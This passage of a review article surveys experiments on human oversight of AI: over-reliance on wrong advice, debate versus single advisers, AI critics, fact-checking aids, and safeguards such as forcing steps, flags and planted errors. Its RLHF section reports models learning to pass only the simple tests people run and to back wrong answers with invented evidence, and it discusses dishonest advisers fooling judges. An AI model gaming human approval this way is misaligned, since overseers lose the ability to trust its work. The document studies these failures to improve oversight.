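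In the final experiment, with no money at stake, people with AI gave only about a quarter as many correct answers as people without it. Many of them must have accepted wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. This is over-reliance even in the strict sense, which covers only mistakes people could have avoided on their own.

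Financial incentives doubled the share of correct answers in the final experiment, and when people had to ask for the advice, incentives made them ask less often. But people still followed the advice too often. The rates in the table imply that people with AI lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about four cents for people without it.

Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments measure how susceptible people are to bad advice, not whether AI helps them overall. Participants never received correct advice that they could wrongly reject, so there is no false rejection rate to compare with the catch rate.

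Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know which model they were using, and leading chatbots often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. Trusting the AI may therefore have been reasonable, even though the researchers had set up the experiment so that this trust would be misplaced. It is harder to excuse the confidence of people who had been willing to say they didn't know until they saw the AI's answer.

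### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed right and wrong advice, so their experiments show how often people followed each. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

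Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

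The chatbot was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51% of the problems overall, slightly more than people without it. But access to the chatbot raised confidence more, from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. By the accuracy formula, a judge with those rates is more accurate than the AI only if the AI is right less than about 73% of the time. The real threshold is lower, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may not find the right one.

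Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a separate reasoning test were less likely to. The reasoning-test result is only a correlation, but like Dissanayake and colleagues' results for programmers, it links unaided skill to catching errors. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said the experiments cleanly demonstrate the effect but don't give a full picture of how people use AI.

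In another experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The last column of the table uses the accuracy formula to estimate how good the AI can be before the judge stops improving on it:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Judge adds accuracy while the AI is right less than |
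|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 62% of the time |
| Bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 84% of the time |

The catch rate doubled while the false rejection rate fell, so these people were judging better and not just becoming more suspicious. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so either could have caused the improvement. Even with both, people did worse with wrong advice than with none. They solved 46% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot.

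### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Unlike the experiments with puzzles and film trivia, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested people on work they were trained to do. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

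| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but it more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases the AI got right would not see how much their experience helped.

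In the main set of 40, 70% of the suggestions were right. The rates in the table imply an overall accuracy on that set of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many they would have rated correctly alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated.

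*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The AI's false alarms led less experienced readers to see aneurysms that weren't there. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern is similar to the one in mammography.

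### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

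When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same procedure and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
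|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. If so, this is a problem for oversight of superhuman systems, because the AI will almost always be better at the task than its overseers.

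Combinations showed a loss in performance when people chose between fixed options, as a judge does, but not when they created something such as text or an image. In more than 95% of the combinations studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested older prediction programs rather than chatbots. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, with only small human checks. The results were much the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on less than a tenth of the results, because few experiments had measured the AI alone.

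Better AI has therefore not solved the problem, as we would expect from the accuracy formula. A person may still be useful as a safeguard against rare disasters. The 2024 analysis also notes that doing better than people working alone can be a sensible goal when an AI doesn't share human values, since nobody would want to let such an AI decide by itself.

### Explanations as a cure

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help judges catch a larger share of wrong answers. A judge can do little with an answer alone except accept or reject it, but if the AI also gives reasons, the judge can check each one, and a wrong answer should need at least one bad reason to support it.

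But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may treat an explanation's fluency, or its mere presence, as a sign of competence instead of studying it closely.

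Links to sources did reduce reliance on wrong answers, and so did explanations that contradicted themselves. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and a more capable AI would probably contradict itself less often.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't check the answer themselves, which is closer to an overseer's position. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half the answers were wrong. The published results imply these rates:

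| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 42% | 25% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 48% | 35% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 53% | 32% |

Seeing an argument for the answer, or the model's full reasoning, made people reject fewer right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides, as in a miniature debate, caught the largest share of wrong answers. But overall they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw the full reasoning. With 25 people per version, a difference of five or six points in the catch rate could also easily be chance. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided version really helped people tell right answers from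 wrong ones is therefore too strong.

Explanations have sometimes helped people correct wrong AI answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the American law-school entrance exam and an AI that was right 60% of the time. They counted how often people replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one, which is a stricter measure than the catch rate. People did this 27.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 47.5% of the time when they also saw its explanation. The explanation also raised agreement with right answers, from 62.5% to 89.2%. People who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time overall, more often than the AI.

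On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no such benefit. People given explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers revealed the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

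One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question line by line against the question's text, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. This is a guess, since each group had only 20 people, but it fits other results. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance there, and people often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

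Explanations may also work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, the two together performed 0.30 standard deviations better than the better one alone, although the margin of error includes zero.

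People received feedback in only ten of the 74 papers, and none of those papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. If feedback makes explanations useful, most experiments on wrong advice underestimate what people could learn to do. But an overseer of a superhuman AI could get this feedback only on practice cases with known answers.

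## Tests of AI-assisted human judges

Since 2022, researchers have tested simple versions of the oversight schemes on people, using tasks with known answers. The experiments from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because their AI models were much weaker than today's. They show how people behave as judges, but those people probably faced clumsier errors and lies than overseers would now.

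### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

In the simplest scheme, the judge questions the AI however they like and then decides. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a chatbot that made frequent mistakes. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which they could search but had no time to read in full. Each task had five participants, but the researchers excluded one from each because that person did so well alone that they hardly needed the chatbot.

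| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

People using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people alone, which the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests is unusual. Participants reported learning to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, and to restart the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. They still accepted some false claims that it stated confidently. On exam questions where the participants' combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

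Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam results and found that people were less likely to get a question right when they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot about it. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone without anyone spotting an error in the chatbot's reasoning, but it stops working once the AI knows everything its judge does. However, longer conversations may reflect harder questions, and their suggested explanation doesn't fit the story questions, which nobody could answer from general knowledge.

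To rule out this strategy, Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions that few could answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right on exactly three of them. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's answer.

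Each person faced one wrong answer, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) ended up rejecting it. The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the right answers. Given those mistaken rejections, they would have needed to reject about 54% of the wrong answers to be more accurate than the AI.

Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well people did. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against an AI that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

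Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% versus 69%).

A second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points the AI suggested looking up. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

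The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who looked up one of the AI's claims and found it was true may have trusted its conclusion too.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Ten people provide only weak evidence, but AI advice may pull judges towards the AI's own accuracy, helping weak judges but making strong ones less accurate.

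### Debate compared with a single adviser

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges who hadn't read the full text two arguments written by people who knew it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

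*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had more success with longer debates. The judges couldn't see the story at all, but the debaters could quote from it. The software marked genuine quotations so judges could trust them. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, who stood in for skilled future AI debaters.

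The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The adviser's answer is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with AI debaters and 21 human judges, selected from 30 after training.

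| | Debaters and advisers | Judges right after a debate | Judges right after hearing a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, notes that letting these judges comment between rounds made little difference.

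An opponent helps a judge mainly by revealing what a dishonest adviser leaves out. In Michael and colleagues' study, human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. In about half of the cases where a judge heard only one human adviser and reached the wrong verdict, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of them. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

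GPT-4 was much worse than the students at deceiving judges, which explains why debate had no advantage there. When GPT-4 acted as a single adviser, judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers but also 26% of its right ones. Khan and colleagues got more persuasive arguments from GPT-4 Turbo by generating 16 versions of each and having another model choose the most convincing.

Debate's ten-point advantage depends on the adviser being wrong half the time. A judge who believed everything that adviser said would be right 50% of the time, but would score 95% with an AI that was right 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in practice, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight scheme had beaten judges advised by a modern AI that could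 choose which answer to defend.

Michael and colleagues chose the harsh comparison as a worst case, in which the AI has learned to sound truthful without being truthful. Their result is good evidence that debate protects judges against an adviser who often lies, but much weaker evidence on whether debate would work better than trusting an AI that is usually honest.

Some of the judges' mistakes look avoidable. In 38% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of them, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could reply.

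Members of the online forum LessWrong tried something similar in a few informal chess games. A weaker player took advice from stronger ones, some of whom were honest while others secretly wanted the player to lose. There were too few games to estimate how often players can tell which advisers are honest.

### When judges already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject that people have strong prior beliefs about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. The study recruited some judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and others who were sceptical of it. They assessed factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser.

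Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups, but the gain was larger for people who accepted the consensus. When those people started out wrong about a claim and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the newest experiment, in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 served as debaters. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from a single adviser.

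The 16-point rise probably overstates the debate's effect. That group happened to start below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so anyone who guessed again would have tended to move back towards 50%. The two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points, which chance could easily produce with fewer than 100 people in each group. However, accuracy also rose after the debate in a separate group, from 52.0% to 63.0%, although that rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

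People in this second group then discussed the case with one another, which did not improve their accuracy. Voting helped slightly. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the result was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individual judges who had seen a debate. This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' suggestion that majority votes could compensate for unreliable judges.

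Judges' confidence also partly predicted their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges.

All these scores are well below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that their debaters could quote from a story that settled the question. The judges in 2026 had to decide which of two plausible accounts of an unfamiliar subject to believe, without verified quotations. Many of the questions that an overseer of a superhuman AI faces would be more like those the 2026 judges had to answer.

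### Critics that find flaws and invent them

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of critique. The researchers trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, though their own summaries were harder to criticise. The researchers also found signs that a model may have knowledge relevant to a flaw without expressing it in a critique.

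In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on code with deliberately inserted bugs, so that there was a known error to find. AI critics, including CriticGPT, which was trained for the task, caught many more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. The reviewers took a median of 50 minutes per task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge they needed, and the researchers caution that better reviewers exist.

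Critics can also report flaws that aren't there. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites McAleese and colleagues, who described a trade-off between how thorough a critic is and how much it invents. Unless the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones, a more thorough critic will raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Jain and colleagues also note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

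### Training an AI to satisfy its judges

In all these experiments, the judge's verdict had no effect on the AI. In practice, companies use human judgements to train their models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the AI to score highly on it. If people approve some wrong answers, the AI can learn to produce more like them.

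In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens by accident. They trained small language models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each story question, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

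The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. On the story questions, people's catch rate fell from 59% to 35% when the reward was based on earlier human verdicts about such answers, and from 53% to 30% when it was based on chatbot users' general preferences. For programs, the catch rate fell by 18 percentage points.

The programming result shows how such training can go wrong. Reviewers usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests available as a stand-in for human approval and rewarded the model whenever its program passed both. The model learned to write programs that passed the kind of tests people think of but failed harder ones. Its programs also became less readable. On the story questions, the models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented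 evidence.

The training made the AI's errors harder to see. Wen and colleagues write that it weakens people's ability to evaluate, but the people hadn't become worse judges, because they assessed both sets of answers during the same study. An overseer whose skill stays the same can therefore judge less accurately even if the AI gets no better at its task, because the AI can get better at making its answers look right.

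The experiment used small models and strict time limits, so the size of the effect may differ for current systems. The judges also had no AI critic or opposing debater, either of which might have exposed some of the invented evidence.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help work best in fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and specially trained raters established which were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of them, while people recruited online were right about 75.1% on their own.

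The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people's majority verdicts. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

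They then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how often individuals were right about the 280 difficult sentences. The last figure in the third row can be calculated from the other figures.

| Help shown | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 79% | 64% |
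| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. With a short debate, in which people saw one AI analysis for each side, their accuracy was 65%, no better than with no help. Jain and colleagues point out that their model had not been trained to argue both sides, and that the debate gave people twice as much to read as any other kind of help.

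Offering to double people's hourly pay if they were accurate enough didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy or reduce their over-reliance. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues also found no benefit from telling people about a possible bonus. Shaw and Nave's participants judged better when they had both a bonus and feedback. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, though the studies used very different tasks.

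When people judged the difficult sentences with the evidence and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But the researchers had let earlier participants join this part of the study. When a later, even more practised group rated sentences, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from practice.

### What AI judges can and cannot show

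Many researchers use AI models as judges because they are cheap and can assess thousands of debates. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates, 54% after hearing a single adviser and 48% with neither. Having so many verdicts also let the researchers vary how persuasive the debaters were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. More persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate.

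*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested which part of a debate helps an AI judge. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, 62.0% when two advisers argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 56.7% after hearing a single adviser. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5%, 82.2% and 73.5%. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides rather than from the replies. If the same is true of people, a company could skip the replies and still get much of debate's benefit.

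Findings about AI judges may not hold for people. In the 2026 experiment with 507 human judges, the researchers also had AI models judge the debates. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled by it.

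These experiments with AI judges also can't show whether judging makes people more skilled, because earlier debates didn't change the model, whereas they might make a person wiser, more trusting or more tired.

### Practice, and judging afterwards without help

Some of the experiments gave people enough practice to improve, but few measured whether they did:

| Experiment | Practice with AI or expert help | Change with practice | Unaided test afterwards |
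|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 100 questions each | 0.7% better in the second half | Yes, but none beforehand |
| Michael and colleagues | Repeated sessions over up to seven months | Not in the main results | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | About seven to nine claims each, on average | None reported | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 48 questions each | Not in the main results | None |
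| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | One debate each | Impossible to measure | Only a related question |
| Jain and colleagues | Varied from person to person | Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% | Yes, but with no comparison group |

Khan and colleagues trained their judges before the main experiment and kept the best ones, so the judges' high scores can't show how much the training helped. The studies of critics measured what people found while they had the critiques, not whether they later became better at finding flaws alone.

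Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study learned the right answer after every question and felt they were getting better at using the chatbot, but their accuracy barely changed. Only five of the eight did better in the second half. All of them answered the unaided questions after the assisted ones. Without an earlier unaided test, nobody can tell whether practising with AI raised or lowered their unaided scores.

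Michael and colleagues also told judges the right answer after every session, so that they could learn from their mistakes. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the single-adviser sessions until June. If practice had greatly improved the judges, this order should have favoured the single adviser, yet judges still did better with debate. But the advisers had also had more practice at arguing by then, so the timing doesn't show how much the judges learned.

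The 2026 experiment with 507 people included an unusual test of whether the effect of a debate carries over to other questions. One group watched a debate about one claim, then answered a question about another claim that was on the same topic but hadn't been covered in the debate. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the questions they answered before the debate. The margin of error around the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that people had learned something about the topic, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew, not that they had become better at judging debates.

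Jain and colleagues came closest to measuring how well people judge without AI after using it. Their unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last. In between, people from the same pool had rated many more sentences, most of them with some form of AI help. Unaided accuracy rose, whereas it should have fallen if that help had made people dependent.

This is the most encouraging result on whether assisted judges can keep their skills, but it can't show that the AI taught them anything. Some people had practised without help, and some had done fact-checking for other research teams. The less able may also have dropped out. The researchers didn't follow individuals over time or compare people who had practised with AI to those who had practised alone.

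The AI's help became less useful as the raters improved. On the difficult sentences, showing them only the evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. By then they were much better than the AI at these sentences, so deferring to it reduced their accuracy more. Help that suits beginners may therefore hinder the same people a few months later.

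None of these experiments randomly assigned judges to practise with or without AI help and tested everyone unaided both before and after. The chess clubs and the Turkish school show that such comparisons are practical. Nobody will know whether debate or critique trains judges or only assists them until someone runs such a comparison with judges and includes wrong answers from the AI in both tests.

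## Ways to keep human judges skilled

AI companies already rely on people to oversee large numbers of AI agents, so they have to choose safeguards before anyone has run that comparison. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that today's agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent produces more plans, actions and text than anyone can read, and it keeps asking for permission, so people start to approve without looking. They also lose practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

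They also describe a feedback loop in systems trained on people's approval. If a tired overseer approves any plan that sounds fluent, training favours fluent plans that are easy to skim, which then get even less scrutiny. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company treats approval as evidence of good work.

Wen and colleagues found in experiments that training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to catch. The evidence that overseeing AI makes people worse judges is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues ran no tests, and they rely heavily on users' own reports and on studies of people who used AI to write or learn. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that authorising a long series of actions is harder than judging a search result, which is true but doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

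### Committing to an answer first

One proposed safeguard is for judges to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps them from anchoring on the AI's answer and gives them practice on every case. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a document-review tool that hides the AI's evaluation until the reviewer has finished, then shows both evaluations side by side. They demonstrated the tool on a research paper but didn't test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

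Experiments on such "forcing" steps have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), the steps reduce deference to AI more reliably than explanations do when people are making one-off decisions. But three such steps failed in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

People who answer first may also cling to their answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It compared the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person who then decides, with one in which a person and the AI answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer. The table shows the results when the first person and the AI disagreed.

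| Who settles the disagreement | AI's right answers accepted | AI's wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

The tie-breaking method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than the usual arrangement. It accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, so it was correct 10.4 points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right 77% of the time. These figures imply that the usual arrangement is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times the harm of rejecting a right one.

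The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Forcing steps can also be frustrating or cumbersome, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that this is often true of the steps that reduce over-reliance most.

A bigger problem is that judges of superhuman AI may have no decent answer to commit to. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 51% of the time, and the tie-breaking method did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations. Someone who can't answer the question could still commit to something smaller, such as a list of what a good answer must get right. Berger and colleagues simulated their method from existing decisions, so they couldn't measure whether it keeps people skilled.

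### Flagging a problem without giving the verdict

The AI can instead mark a line of code or a step in an argument and leave the judge to work out whether anything is wrong. Poulidis recommends such alerts in INSEAD Knowledge, calling them "attention signals". But every player in the chess-club trial received automatic tips, so the trial can't show how much the tips helped.

Some evidence supports the general idea. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did better when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict, at least until they became more practised. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. A good flag should make checking easier, because the judge has less to search. But in another experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, people who saw part of the AI's solution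 relied on wrong answers more than those who saw all of it. Withholding information can therefore increase over-reliance if the judge needs it to find the mistake.

The main drawback of flags is that people may treat anything unflagged as safe. This matters at AI companies, where people mostly see flagged work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewers who see only flagged work also get no practice at finding the kinds of error that the monitors miss. A company could give them a random sample of unflagged work, though most of it would contain no errors.

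### Planting known errors

A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by hiding known errors in their routine work. Airports have long done this with X-ray screeners. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of a small percentage of bags, and when a screener presses the alarm button, it immediately shows whether the threat was planted. This gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. They also see threats more often, which should help because people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

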